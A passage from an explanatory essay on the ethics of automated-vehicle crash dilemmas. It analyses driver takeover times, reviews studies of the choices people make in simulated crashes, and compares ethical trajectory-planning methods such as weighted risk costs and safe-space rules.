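Without braking, the car reaches the obstacle after a time *t* = *d*/*v*. Dividing both sides by *v* gives

*t* < *v*/(2*a*)

With full braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop in time if the obstacle is at least 1.7 seconds away at 100 km/h, 2.3 seconds at 130 km/h, or 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h in town. If a driver at 100 km/h has more than 1.7 seconds, nobody needs to choose whom to hit, because the car could stop by braking at once. If the driver has less, that is shorter than the average takeover and hardly more than it takes to move the hands to the wheel.

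The limit applies to a car that keeps its speed during the wait. A car that brakes during the wait takes longer to reach the obstacle, up to twice the limit, or 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h. It takes that long only if it has almost stopped when it gets there. In the running case, braking adds only about half a second.

Waiting is costly because all the braking has to happen in what remains of the 40 metres.

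| Delay before full braking | Speed on reaching the people | Share of the original energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 km/h | 17% |
| 0.5 s | 68 km/h | 46% |
| 1.0 s | 86 km/h | 75% |
| 1.4 s or more | 100 km/h | 100% |

Waiting one second before braking leaves the car with more than four times as much energy at impact. Few drivers would brake even that quickly. In the 5-second group of Gold and colleagues, drivers first braked deliberately after 2.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about 3% of such drivers would have touched the brake before the car in the running case reached the pedestrians. Greater urgency might speed some of them up, but an average driver would have to react about half a second faster, which is a large part of the whole reaction time.

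### Where the limit does not hold

The calculation assumes good brakes, a dry road and a stationary obstacle. Tyres grip less on ice, and if that cuts the available deceleration to 2 m/s², a car at 100 km/h needs 193 metres to stop and the limit rises to 6.9 seconds. Many drivers could take over in that time, but they would find it harder to steer, since steering relies on the same tyre grip as braking.

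If the brakes fail completely, the limit disappears, because *a* is close to zero and the car may travel a long way before it hits anything. The driver might then have time to steer onto an empty verge. Heavy vehicles also raise the limit, but by less. A lorry at 80 km/h that can slow by only 5 m/s² has a limit of 2.2 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a car braking fully from the same speed. Any delay before the brakes reach full force adds its full length to the limit, so a delay of 0.3 seconds would raise the limit at 100 km/h from 1.7 to 2.0 seconds.

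Some hazards are visible long before they become emergencies. A system may detect children playing beside the road 150 metres ahead without knowing whether one of them will run out. A driver at 100 km/h would have 5.4 seconds to respond, which makes a takeover more feasible. The car could also use those seconds to slow down, which might remove the dilemma and would often make a takeover less necessary.

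The formula does not cover moving hazards either. Stopping does not protect a car from a vehicle that is about to hit it from behind, as in Goodall's example of the distracted driver approaching a pedestrian crossing. An oncoming vehicle leaves less time because both vehicles are moving. There is no general rule that a dilemma leaves less than two seconds in such cases, so engineers have to work out the time for each situation.

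### When handing over does less harm

Time enters the moral comparison through the chance that the driver acts soon enough to make a difference. Call this chance *p*. Let *H* stand for the harm to be expected in each case, on whatever scale the designers use. Handing over is better than letting the car act only if

*p* × *H*(driver acts) + (1 − *p*) × *H*(nobody acts) < *H*(car acts)

The left side is the average harm over many similar handovers, including those in which the driver is too late. Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose that five people are seriously injured if nobody acts, two if the car brakes at once, and one if a driver acts in time. With *p* at 3%, handing over leads to an average of

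0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 5 = 4.88

serious injuries, compared with two if the car acts. The driver is better than the car in this example, but almost never gets the chance to show it. Handing over becomes the better policy only when *p* exceeds 75%. Even if a timely driver could save everyone, *p* would have to exceed 60%.

Now suppose that the emergency develops over seven seconds on an icy road and that 90% of drivers act in time. With the same harms, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and handing over is better only because drivers have more time.

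A sensible design would have the car act while it waits for the driver. If it brakes at once and the driver can still steer, the harm when the driver does nothing is the same as when the car acts alone, which is two injuries in this example. The rule then depends only on whether drivers who intervene reduce or increase the harm on average. If they always reduce it to one injury, a 3% chance of intervention lowers the average from 2 to 1.97. If half of them reduce it to one and the other half swerve and injure four, the average rises to about 2.02.

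Designers would have trouble estimating the real values. The chance *p* depends on the driver and what they were just doing. Liang and colleagues regard steering and pedal sensors as well-tested ways to predict takeover time, and cameras that follow the driver's gaze as promising but less established. Even if *p* is high for the average driver, that would do little to protect a cyclist whose safety depends on a driver who is slow to take over.

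The harm values depend on judgement as well as measurement. Counting injuries gives the cyclist and each pedestrian equal weight, and someone who thinks a car may not steer into a bystander to save others would reject that method whatever the total. The expected harm under the driver is especially uncertain, because reaction times measure when people act, not whom they steer towards.

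## What do drivers choose when a takeover decides who is harmed?

Defenders of takeover expect that drivers who act in time will follow their own moral judgement. Researchers cannot test this in real crashes, so they describe a crash to people, show them one on a screen or stage one in a driving simulator.

### A cliff or a group of pedestrians

Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, put a dilemma to 500 university students in Seoul. Half watched videos of a Level 3 car driving itself, and the other half read a description. The car approaches a fork at 100 km/h, too fast to stop. One road leads over a cliff, and a group of pedestrians blocks the other. The car announces which road it will follow. The driver can leave control with the car, or take over and choose either road.

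The video group first watched three practice drives. In the last one, the car announced that it would take the cliff road and then went over the edge, which showed them that it would do what it announced. The test video stopped just before the crash, and there was no time limit for answering. All participants first said what they would do if the car was heading for the cliff, and then imagined that it was heading for the pedestrians.

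| Choice (500 participants) | Car heading for the cliff | Car heading for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Leave control with the car | 59 (11.8%) | 203 (40.6%) |
| Take over and follow the car's road | 202 (40.4%) | 106 (21.2%) |
| Take over and switch roads | 239 (47.8%) | 191 (38.2%) |
| All who take over | 441 (88.2%) | 297 (59.4%) |

Ju and Kim also found that, among participants who wanted the same road as the car, 77.4% would still take over if the car was heading for the cliff, but only 34.3% would if it was heading for the pedestrians. The second and third rows of the table are calculated from these percentages.

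### Self-preservation, or a wish to decide

Ju and Kim attribute the results to self-preservation. In their view, drivers who know they are in danger want control whatever the car is going to do, while many who know they are safe would rather leave the decision and the responsibility to the car.

Self-preservation could explain the 239 participants who would take the wheel from a car bound for the cliff and drive into the pedestrians. It does not explain the 202 who would take over and drive off the cliff themselves, which the car was already about to do. Ju and Kim did not ask for reasons, but some may have wanted to make the decision about their own death themselves, as Millar's comparison with a dying patient would suggest. Others may have hoped that a person at the wheel could find an escape, even though the question ruled this out.

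The evidence that drivers try to avoid responsibility is also mixed. Of the 309 participants who accepted the pedestrians' deaths when the car was already heading for them, 203 left the car in control. But doing nothing was also the easiest way to get that outcome. In a separate question about who is responsible for an accident when driver and car disagree, about 56% of those who left the car in control named the driver, compared with 52% of those who took over. The difference was not statistically significant. People who let the car hit the pedestrians were therefore no more inclined to hold the car responsible than those who took over, at least when asked about a disagreement.

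The car's announced course also affected participants' choices. When the car was heading for the cliff, 47.8% chose to hit the pedestrians, but when it was heading for the pedestrians, 61.8% accepted that outcome. The same people answered both questions, so at least 70 of them accepted the pedestrians' deaths only when the car was already on that course. This could be a considered moral view, since many people think killing is worse than letting die and that nobody has to give up their own life for strangers. The fixed order of the questions may also have contributed. Either way, engineers who choose the car's default course would influence who is harmed, even if the driver can overrule it.

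About nine in ten participants said that a car should give control to the driver in an emergency, but two in five would not use that control either to save the pedestrians or to hit them. Ju and Kim worry that drivers who feel safe will take over late and make crashes worse. They suggest that the car should warn drivers who are in danger but not tell safe drivers what it plans to do, because they might then leave the decision to the car. This might produce more takeovers, but it is a poor way to obtain moral judgement, because a driver who does not know that the car is about to hit someone lacks the main moral reason for taking over.

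### Taking the wheel in a simulator

In the master's thesis *Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)*, Moran (2024) had 36 participants each complete 12 trials in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The car drove itself along a city street until two pedestrians, 35 metres ahead, began to cross from opposite sides. Participants took over by turning the wheel or pressing the brake. Without braking, they had about 2.9 seconds before reaching the pedestrians, roughly twice as long as in the running case. Moran halved the strength of the brakes so that drivers would have to steer.

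A label above each pedestrian gave an occupation or some other description. Moran was testing psychological value theory, which holds that people assign values to lives, much as they do to goods, and compare these values when they choose. In earlier surveys, participants had valued different kinds of people on a scale where a chimpanzee counted as 1,000. Moran sorted nine labels into three groups:

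| Group | Labels | Median values |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Paedophile, terrorist, rapist | 0 |
| Medium | Celebrity, billionaire, judge | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| High | Police officer, orphan, soldier | 10,000 to 15,000 |

The theory predicts that drivers will usually hit the pedestrian with the lower value, and do so more consistently as the difference between the two values grows. It also predicts that they will react more slowly when the values are close, because the choice is harder.

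The first prediction held only loosely. When the gap was widest and the higher-value pedestrian was on the left, drivers hit the lower-value pedestrian on the right in about 81% of trials, according to Moran's average scores. When the positions were reversed, they hit the lower-value pedestrian in only about 59%. Drivers tended to stay in their starting lane whatever the labels, and a wall along the left side of the street may have discouraged them from swerving left. Some older participants had trouble reading the labels in time. Moran's statistical tests treated every trial as independent, although each driver contributed up to 12, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

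Drivers looked more towards the pedestrian they went on to hit. Moran takes this to mean that they aimed at the lower-value pedestrian rather than steering away from the higher-value one. But drivers generally look where they are going, so their gaze may simply have followed their steering. Gaze was less strongly linked to the pedestrians' values, and that link was statistically significant only when Moran left out the trials in which both pedestrians had equal value.

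The second prediction failed because drivers did not take longer to react when the values were close. In the earlier surveys, participants reacted and chose in a single step. In the simulator, drivers took over by reflex, braking or starting to steer as soon as something happened, and made any moral choice about whom to hit only afterwards.

Where the labels influenced drivers, they led them to rank people by social worth, which is not the judgement that defenders of takeover have in mind. A driver on a real road also cannot see whether someone is a judge or a terrorist.

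### Reflex and reflection

*Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers’ Ethical Choices?* (Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, 2019) compared what 16 drivers did in a simulated crash with what they later called the most ethical response. The participants drove manually throughout. After more than ten uneventful minutes, a lorry pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into their lane, and their brakes failed. They could hit the lorry head-on, swerve right into barriers or swerve left into the bus.

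Nine drivers steered left, three steered right and four did not swerve. The researchers counted the last two groups, seven drivers in all (43.75%), as having spared the bus, but there is no way to tell whether the four who did not swerve meant to protect anyone. After watching a video of the crash, 11 drivers (68.75%) named a response that would have spared the bus.

Only eight of the 16 drivers had done what they later called most ethical. Given the totals for answers and actions, chance alone would produce seven or eight matches, so the result is no evidence of a link between the two. It is not firm evidence against one either, because the sample is tiny and the difference between answers and actions was not statistically significant. None of the drivers described the event as an ethical choice, and they may not have noticed that the other vehicle was a school bus. They were already driving,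 so someone who had just looked up from a film would probably have noticed less.

In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025) report mixed earlier findings on whether drivers act as they would prefer to. They suggest that drivers may not take in everything that is happening, or may steer by reflex, for example to the right, and that this problem especially affects studies with only one scenario. Most drivers in the school-bus scenario went left, so a habit of turning right cannot explain that result, but they may have swerved away from the lorry without thinking about the bus.

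People's answers depend on how long they have to decide, even when they do not have to drive. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019), participants saw pictures adapted from the Moral Machine, a large online survey of crash dilemmas, and chose whether an automated car should kill a pedestrian or its own passenger. In the first of seven studies, 21.5% of those told to answer within five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds.

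The gap between hurried and unhurried participants grew in some conditions when the car carried two passengers. Among people who imagined themselves as the lone pedestrian, 4.3% of hurried participants sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 60.0% of unhurried ones, although these groups were small. Frank and colleagues conclude that people who answer quickly follow a simple rule against harming an innocent pedestrian, while those who answer more slowly give more weight to the number of lives. That cannot be the whole explanation, because time pressure also affected choices when there was one life on each side.

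The online studies may have exaggerated the effect of time pressure. In the first, the researchers removed almost a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly under time pressure or too quickly without it. In a later laboratory study in Denmark, 128 people made 84 decisions each and the researchers excluded nobody. Time pressure lowered the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 29% there, compared with 56% in the first online study.

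Even the hurried participants had more than three times as long as a driver in the running case, and they had nothing to do but look at two pictures. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who wants the driver's own judgement to decide. If a person would give one answer in five seconds and another in thirty, the considered answer better reflects that person's judgement, but an emergency takeover leaves time only for the hurried one.

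### The view from inside the car

A takeover gives the decision to someone with a personal stake in the result. In the Danish study, participants without time pressure sacrificed the pedestrians in 57.9% of decisions when they imagined being a passenger, 49.6% as observers and 43.1% when they imagined being a pedestrian. The bias has limits, since only about a third of those in the passenger's position in the first online study chose to sacrifice the pedestrian. But a driver always decides from inside the car, and pedestrians have no similar chance to decide.

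People also seem to expect more of whoever sits behind the wheel. In another of their studies, Frank and colleagues showed 302 people a self-driving car with one passenger, who sat in either the driver's seat or the back. The passenger had no control in either seat, but the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were more than twice as high when the passenger sat in the back. Participants apparently treated the person in front as partly responsible for the car. At Level 3 the person in that seat can take over, which might strengthen the effect.

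An argument for takeover could also appeal to how drivers feel when the car decides for them. In *Let the Driver off the Hook?* (2024), Kuhn, Reit and colleagues gave 33 people from a university an eight-minute simulator ride in a fully autonomous car, then showed them pictures of a child running into the road and four possible outcomes: the car hits a lorry and kills the participant, hits an elderly person on the pavement, hits the child, or stops in time.

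| Average rating | Participant dies | Elderly person dies | Child dies | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 2.26 | 2.52 | 2.88 | 1.11 |
| Sadness | 2.84 | 2.91 | 3.13 | 1.29 |
| Well-being | 2.31 | 2.75 | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Intention to use such a car | 3.17 | 3.39 | 3.15 | 4.97 |

Participants felt most disgust when the child died, significantly more than at their own death. Well-being was lowest after the participant's own death, but only 0.03 points lower than after the child's. That difference is far too small to support Kuhn and colleagues' suggestion that people put themselves first. Any death made participants less willing to use the car, and their willingness did not differ significantly by who died. Recordings of brain activity and facial expressions showed no clear differences either.

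Nobody in this experiment had a choice, so it cannot show whether drivers would feel better or worse if they, rather than the car, had decided that the child would die.

### Known outcomes and disabled brakes

The five main studies measured quite different things, and only one included a real change of control.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Real takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
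| Ju and Kim | 500 students | Stated intention, without a time limit | No |
| Moran | 36 adults, just over half of them older than 32 | A reflex, then a hurried choice | Yes |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 16 drivers aged 30 to 55 | A reflex at the wheel, then a considered judgement | No |
| Frank and colleagues | Online participants in the US and 128 people in a Danish laboratory | Hurried or considered judgement about what a car should do | No |
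| Kuhn and colleagues | 33 people from a university | Feelings about pictured outcomes | No |

The clearest evidence about willingness to take over therefore comes from people who never took over. The students in Seoul were 23 years old on average, and 29% had no driving licence. Older drivers might choose differently, but Ju and Kim cite conflicting research. In one study, older adults were more reluctant to harm anyone for the sake of the majority, while in another they were more willing than middle-aged people to accept cars that put their occupants first.

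*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, argues that engineers may be able to rely more on moral choices recorded in virtual reality because the setting is closer to real life. But several of Moran's participants said the simulator felt like a video game. Participants also expected emergencies, and Moran discarded 65 trials in which they reacted within 0.4 seconds, too soon for a genuine response.

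Most of the scenarios also told people who would die. A real driver sees people in the road and has to guess whether they will get out of the way, whether the car will stop and how badly a collision would hurt them. Even in the running case, some of the pedestrians might survive if the car brakes fully from the start. A driver who would sacrifice one life for several in a survey might therefore reasonably prefer braking to steering into the cyclist.

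Moran's experiment is the closest to the running case because its drivers chose between two people in the road. Self-preservation could affect how they steered, as the wall beside the street shows, but it gave them no basis for deciding which pedestrian deserved protection.

The researchers had to rule out or weaken braking to force drivers to choose. Ju and Kim told participants that braking could not save them, Moran made the brakes half as strong, and Pradhan and colleagues made them fail. Even so, 14 of the 16 drivers in the school-bus experiment pressed the brake pedal, and many of Moran's participants braked early in the hope of hitting nobody. Drivers usually first try to avoid the dilemma by braking, which an automated car can do sooner.

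On this evidence, drivers who take over in an emergency do not exercise the moral judgement that defenders of takeover expect. The 202 students who said they would take the wheel and drive off the cliff may well have been expressing a moral conviction, but they had a clear account of the outcomes and unlimited time to answer, and a driver in the running case has neither. The experiments do not show whether drivers would judge better in slower cases, such as the cyclist and the double yellow lines, because none of them gave a driver several minutes to decide and then handed over control.

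## How can ethical judgement be built into a car's control system?

The planner is the part of an automated car's software that chooses its path. At each moment it generates many possible movements, scores them and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. Engineers can build ethical judgement into the planner by ruling out some movements whatever their score, or by choosing which factors determine the score. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes existing methods similarly, as constraints, cost functions or decision rules.

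### From predictions to a chosen path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out a complete planner of this kind and made its code public. It works in four steps:

1. It generates candidate trajectories. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed along it, so braking hard in the lane and braking gently while steering left are different trajectories. For each one, the planner estimates the risk to every road user it has detected.
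2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a fixed limit on risk, for example, drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
4. It carries out the cheapest one and starts again at the next time step.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. The planner then calculates how likely the car is to occupy the same space as that road user.

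Harm is a number from 0 to 1, which Geisslinger and colleagues base on how often people suffered serious injuries in American crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes each party's speed:

change in speed = closing speed × other party's mass ÷ combined mass

In the running case, a car that brakes fully reaches the pedestrians at 11.5 metres per second. If the car weighs 1,500 kg and a pedestrian weighs 75 kg, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 11 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. An S-shaped curve converts this change, Δ*v*, into harm:

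*H* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁ × Δ*v* − *c*₂))

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ come from the crash records, and *c*₂ depends on where the impact occurs. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve from vehicle occupants.

Each road user's risk for a trajectory is then the highest value at any moment along it, because adding up the values from every moment would count the same collision several times.

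Even this technical step involves moral choices. Geisslinger and colleagues left out age, gender and property damage, and declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

### Risk without an ethics module

A planner affects who is in danger even if nobody has programmed ethics into it. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. Every extra centimetre of room for the cyclist brings the car closer to the lorry. A planner that scores only speed and comfort will still settle on some distance, and that distance divides the risk between the cyclist and the people in the car. The IEAI, the Munich institute behind the ethical planner, writes in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* that ordinary trajectory planning implicitly decides which road users face more risk.

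Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview with the engineer Chris Gerdes, describes an industry example called responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping enough distance around a car that no collisions would happen if everyone followed them. The rules do not explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, but the car will still do something when one is about to happen. According to Gerdes, manufacturers had generally rejected the idea of sacrificing whoever's death would harm society least, and said that they were programming cars to be safe. He thought this was fair, but that it was also fair to ask what their cars would do in a dilemma. His summary does not describe any particular car's software.

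The car's behaviour also depends on whose view of the danger its planner uses. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out that a car may calculate that it can safely cut in front of another vehicle, while the people in that vehicle cannot anticipate the manoeuvre. They built a planner that can minimise the risk estimated from the automated car's position (egoistic), the risk estimated from the other road users' positions (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). At a simulated T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, whereas the altruistic and collective versions let the vehicle pass first.

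Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective setting lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the automated car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk cost because it put so much risk on the automated car. These figures depend partly on three levels of uncertainty that the researchers set by hand, because they had no established model of how well other road users can predict an automated car.

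### Hard constraints

A constraint excludes a trajectory however well it scores in other respects. The United Nations rule on swerving, for example, prohibits steering into the cyclist in the running case. Constraints are easy to explain, and an inspector can check whether a car obeys them.

Rules are harder to apply when every trajectory breaks one. A rule that the car must never hit anyone gives no guidance when hitting someone is unavoidable. Geisslinger and colleagues deal with this through their levels of validity. In normal driving, the planner compares trajectories on risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no trajectory is fully valid, it compares them on risk alone until a valid one is available again.

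Geisslinger and colleagues' main ethical constraint is a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car has to stay behind, however late this makes the passenger. The limit cannot be zero, because a car allowed no risk would never move. One of the specialists interviewed by Suryana and colleagues made the same point. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit, and argue that all road users have an interest in what it is because people outside the car bear part of the risk.

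### Weighted risk costs

For trajectories at the same level of validity, Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles in one formula. With simplified symbols, it is

risk cost = *b* × *B* + *e* × *E* + *m* × *M* − *b* × *R*

where *b*, *e* and *m* are weights that someone has to choose.

- *B* is the average risk across all road users. Minimising it is the utilitarian part of the formula.
- *E* is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it is lowest when everyone faces the same risk.
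- *M* is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Raising it to a power of 1 or more can reduce its influence.
- *R* is a discount for responsibility. It makes the risk to people who caused the danger count for less, though never for nothing.

Because *M* ignores probability, a 1% chance of a harm of 0.9 counts as worse than a 90% chance of a harm of 0.3, although its expected harm is 30 times smaller. Geisslinger and colleagues say that giving the discount *R* the same weight as *B* keeps the planner from ever raising a responsible person's risk without any benefit. This is true only if *R*, like *B*, is divided by the number of road users, and their printed formula omits that division. Without it, a large enough discount would reward the car for endangering the person at fault.

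They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility discount. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The ethical and selfish planners both made everyone safer than the standard one did. Judging by the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but others faced much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

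The simulated crashes are weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under it and the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in their risk model. The clearest benefit is therefore in estimated risk rather than injuries. The simulations were also limited because other road users did not react to the car. In February 2023, the researchers' university announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

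*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticises how the formula combines its principles. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the criticism, some of the principles are taken out of context and can conflict in certain scenarios. They add that the planner does not account for differences in how severely a collision affects each party. This second criticism seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

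### Three trajectories in the running case

The running case shows how the principles conflict. Suppose the planner has three trajectories left and there is only one pedestrian. The figures are invented and represent risks, or expected harms.

| Trajectory | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Highest individual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
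| B: brake and swerve | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| C: brake and swerve partly | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Minimising total harm selects B. Protecting the worst-off person selects C, because nobody's expected harm under C is above 0.12. A rule against swerving into people who were not in danger selects A. With three pedestrians, each facing the harm in the table, the totals would be 0.92 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.60 for C, which would strengthen the case for B on total harm.

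The choice of weights can affect the planner's decision more than the measurements do. If the planner considers only average risk and inequality, weighted equally, A scores 0.31, B scores 0.19 and C scores 0.12. It chooses C, which has the lowest score but the highest total harm. It chooses B only if average risk has more than three times the weight of inequality.

The inequality term can also make the planner put the occupant in more danger for nobody's benefit. A fourth trajectory might be identical to C except that the occupant's expected harm is only 0.03. It would be better for the occupant and no worse for anyone else, but its average risk and inequality would add up to 0.15, compared with 0.12 for C, so the planner would choose C. Philosophers call this levelling down. Engineers could prevent it by first removing any trajectory that is worse for someone and better for no one.

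Responsibility can change the answer again. If the pedestrian has stepped out illegally and the planner discounts harm to the pedestrian by more than 24%, A has a lower total than B. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that responsibility is hard to judge, because someone who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker. Sensors would record much the same movement in both cases.

### Why the car might never swerve into someone

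In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the philosopher Rob Lawlor (2021) argues that a car should swerve only if it can do so without putting others at risk. He thinks this holds even if, in the well-known thought experiment, it is right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

In one of Lawlor's examples, seven people are waiting to cross a road. One runs across the car's lane and gets clear, five follow too late and are caught in front of the car, and one stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve towards the runner, or mount the pavement and hit the person who waited. If only the number of casualties mattered, the last two options would be equally good, but hitting the person on the pavement seems much worse. Lawlor explains this with the idea of safe spaces, which include pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands. He extends the idea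 to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, so the runner in the empty lane is also protected.

He could have appealed to blame instead, since the five were reckless. But a gust of wind can blow a careful pedestrian into the road, and when a motorcyclist jumps a red light, the passenger has done nothing wrong. A car can also detect a person's position much more easily than their fault.

Lawlor argues that the inside of the car is also a safe space, because a passenger in a law-abiding car has done nothing wrong either. The car in Millar's tunnel problem should therefore not sacrifice its passenger. Safe spaces limit what a car may do to reduce casualties, but they do not require it to protect everyone inside them. For example, a car need not ram another vehicle to stop it from mounting the pavement.

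The rule sacrifices the most expected lives when the risk to a bystander is small. Lawlor imagines a lorry that suddenly appears in front of a car carrying five people. If the car stays on course, there is a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each occupant a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1.8 if the car stays on course and 0.01 if it swerves, but Lawlor would still not let it swerve. He compares swerving to a surgeon exposing a healthy patient to a 1% risk of death, without consent, to save five others.

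The comparison is not convincing. The surgeon uses the patient to save the others, whereas the pedestrian's presence does nothing to help the people in the car. And someone who did not know whether she would be in the car or on the pavement would be much safer if cars swerved in this situation. Lawlor concedes that the cases differ, and would allow a swerve if the risk to others were negligible, but he does not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible. In the running case, the cyclist's risk from a swerve is far from negligible, so the argument for A is stronger there.

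If the people step out onto a pedestrian crossing, they are in a safe space too, and if the cyclist has strayed onto a motorway, neither party should be there. In either case, Lawlor's rule would still have the car brake in its lane, but the idea of safe spaces would no longer explain why.

Gerdes reaches the same answer through traffic law. He and colleagues at Ford studied legislation, court decisions and jury instructions, and concluded that drivers already have a social contract, under which they owe each other a duty of care and may break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. A car may cross a double yellow line to miss a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If someone else causes the danger, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person "without dragging anybody else into it", as he told Stanford HAI. In the running example, the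 car brakes without endangering the cyclist. In 2023, Ford was using the work to develop requirements for automated vehicles.

Writing in his own name in *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, defends braking as the default. His main reason is that the results of a swerve are so uncertain. A car that leaves its lane may encounter people it has not detected, and one that leaves the road may roll over or lose its grip. He adds that dilemmas usually start with someone breaking the law, and that it is questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against those of the people who caused the danger. He also sees no point in a takeover request moments before a collision, so a Level 3 car needs this default as much as a Level 4 car does.

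### Counting more than injuries

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, propose a broader score. Their approach, Augmented Utilitarianism, combines the consequences of an action with the nature of the action and the character of whoever performs it. In its simplest form, the value of a situation *x* is

*U*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ(*x*))

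Each *A*ᵢ is a morally relevant attribute, such as physical harm or legality. The function *u*ᵢ turns its level into a score, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and Σ sums the weighted scores. Society is supposed to supply the attributes and weights and revise them as its values change.

To find suitable attributes, Gros and colleagues adapted a list from medical ethics and asked 100 people how relevant each attribute was in a series of traffic scenes. The scenes were either critical, with lives at stake, or non-critical, showing ordinary driving.

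| Mean relevance (1 to 5) | Critical scenes | Non-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Moral responsibility of the person at risk | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Participants cared less about the law and the car when lives were at stake, which suggests the weights should change with the danger. About half thought the list was incomplete. After reading their suggestions, Gros and colleagues added environmental harm and energy efficiency to it.

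These scores show that people think physical harm is more relevant than legality, but they can't yet be used as weights because they don't show how much extra risk of injury would justify crossing a double line. The attributes can also bring back distinctions that participants rejected. Participants gave social status the lowest score, but some counted a father's death as causing more psychological harm because his family would grieve, so a planner that used psychological harm as an attribute would value parents above single people. The participants were all under 35 and mostly students. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet turned the method into a driving algorithm.

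Engineers could also let software learn its weights from human judgements. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) adapts a method widely used to train chatbots. A reward model learns to predict which outcomes people prefer, and the driving software then learns to choose actions that the model rates highly. One version aims to minimise casualties, while another follows Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. The evaluation uses 200 collision scenarios annotated by people. Learning the weights avoids writing them by hand, but makes them harder to inspect. Hölzer argues that regulators could test a learning algorithm only against a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which does not exist yet.

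### Where the values could come from

The best-known public survey is the Moral Machine, which collected 40 million responses in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Participants chose between two outcomes and tended to save the larger group, the young, people who obeyed the law and people of high social status. On this evidence, a car in the running case should choose B if there are several pedestrians.

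Many of the criticisms concern the forced choice. Hölzer describes a much smaller study, by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, that let people say a car should treat both sides equally. With that option, support for saving people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally. But 53.1% still preferred to spare those who were obeying the law.

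It is disputed whether most people in the study still preferred to save more lives. In a 2025 book on self-driving cars, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6% still wanted to save as many people as possible and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair may have swapped the figures. If he is right, one of the most popular arguments for B loses much of its support. Either way, "treat them equally" does not specify a trajectory, so a car that follows this answer still has to brake, swerve or choose at random.

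Gros and colleagues object that nobody can tell why participants chose as they did. They may have saved children because children are vulnerable, or because they have lived less of their lives. The reason matters to a programmer because only vulnerability would also justify saving a frail old man. The answers also varied between groups of countries, and Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would need a different version for each country. Too few people in Africa took part for the researchers to identify a separate pattern there.

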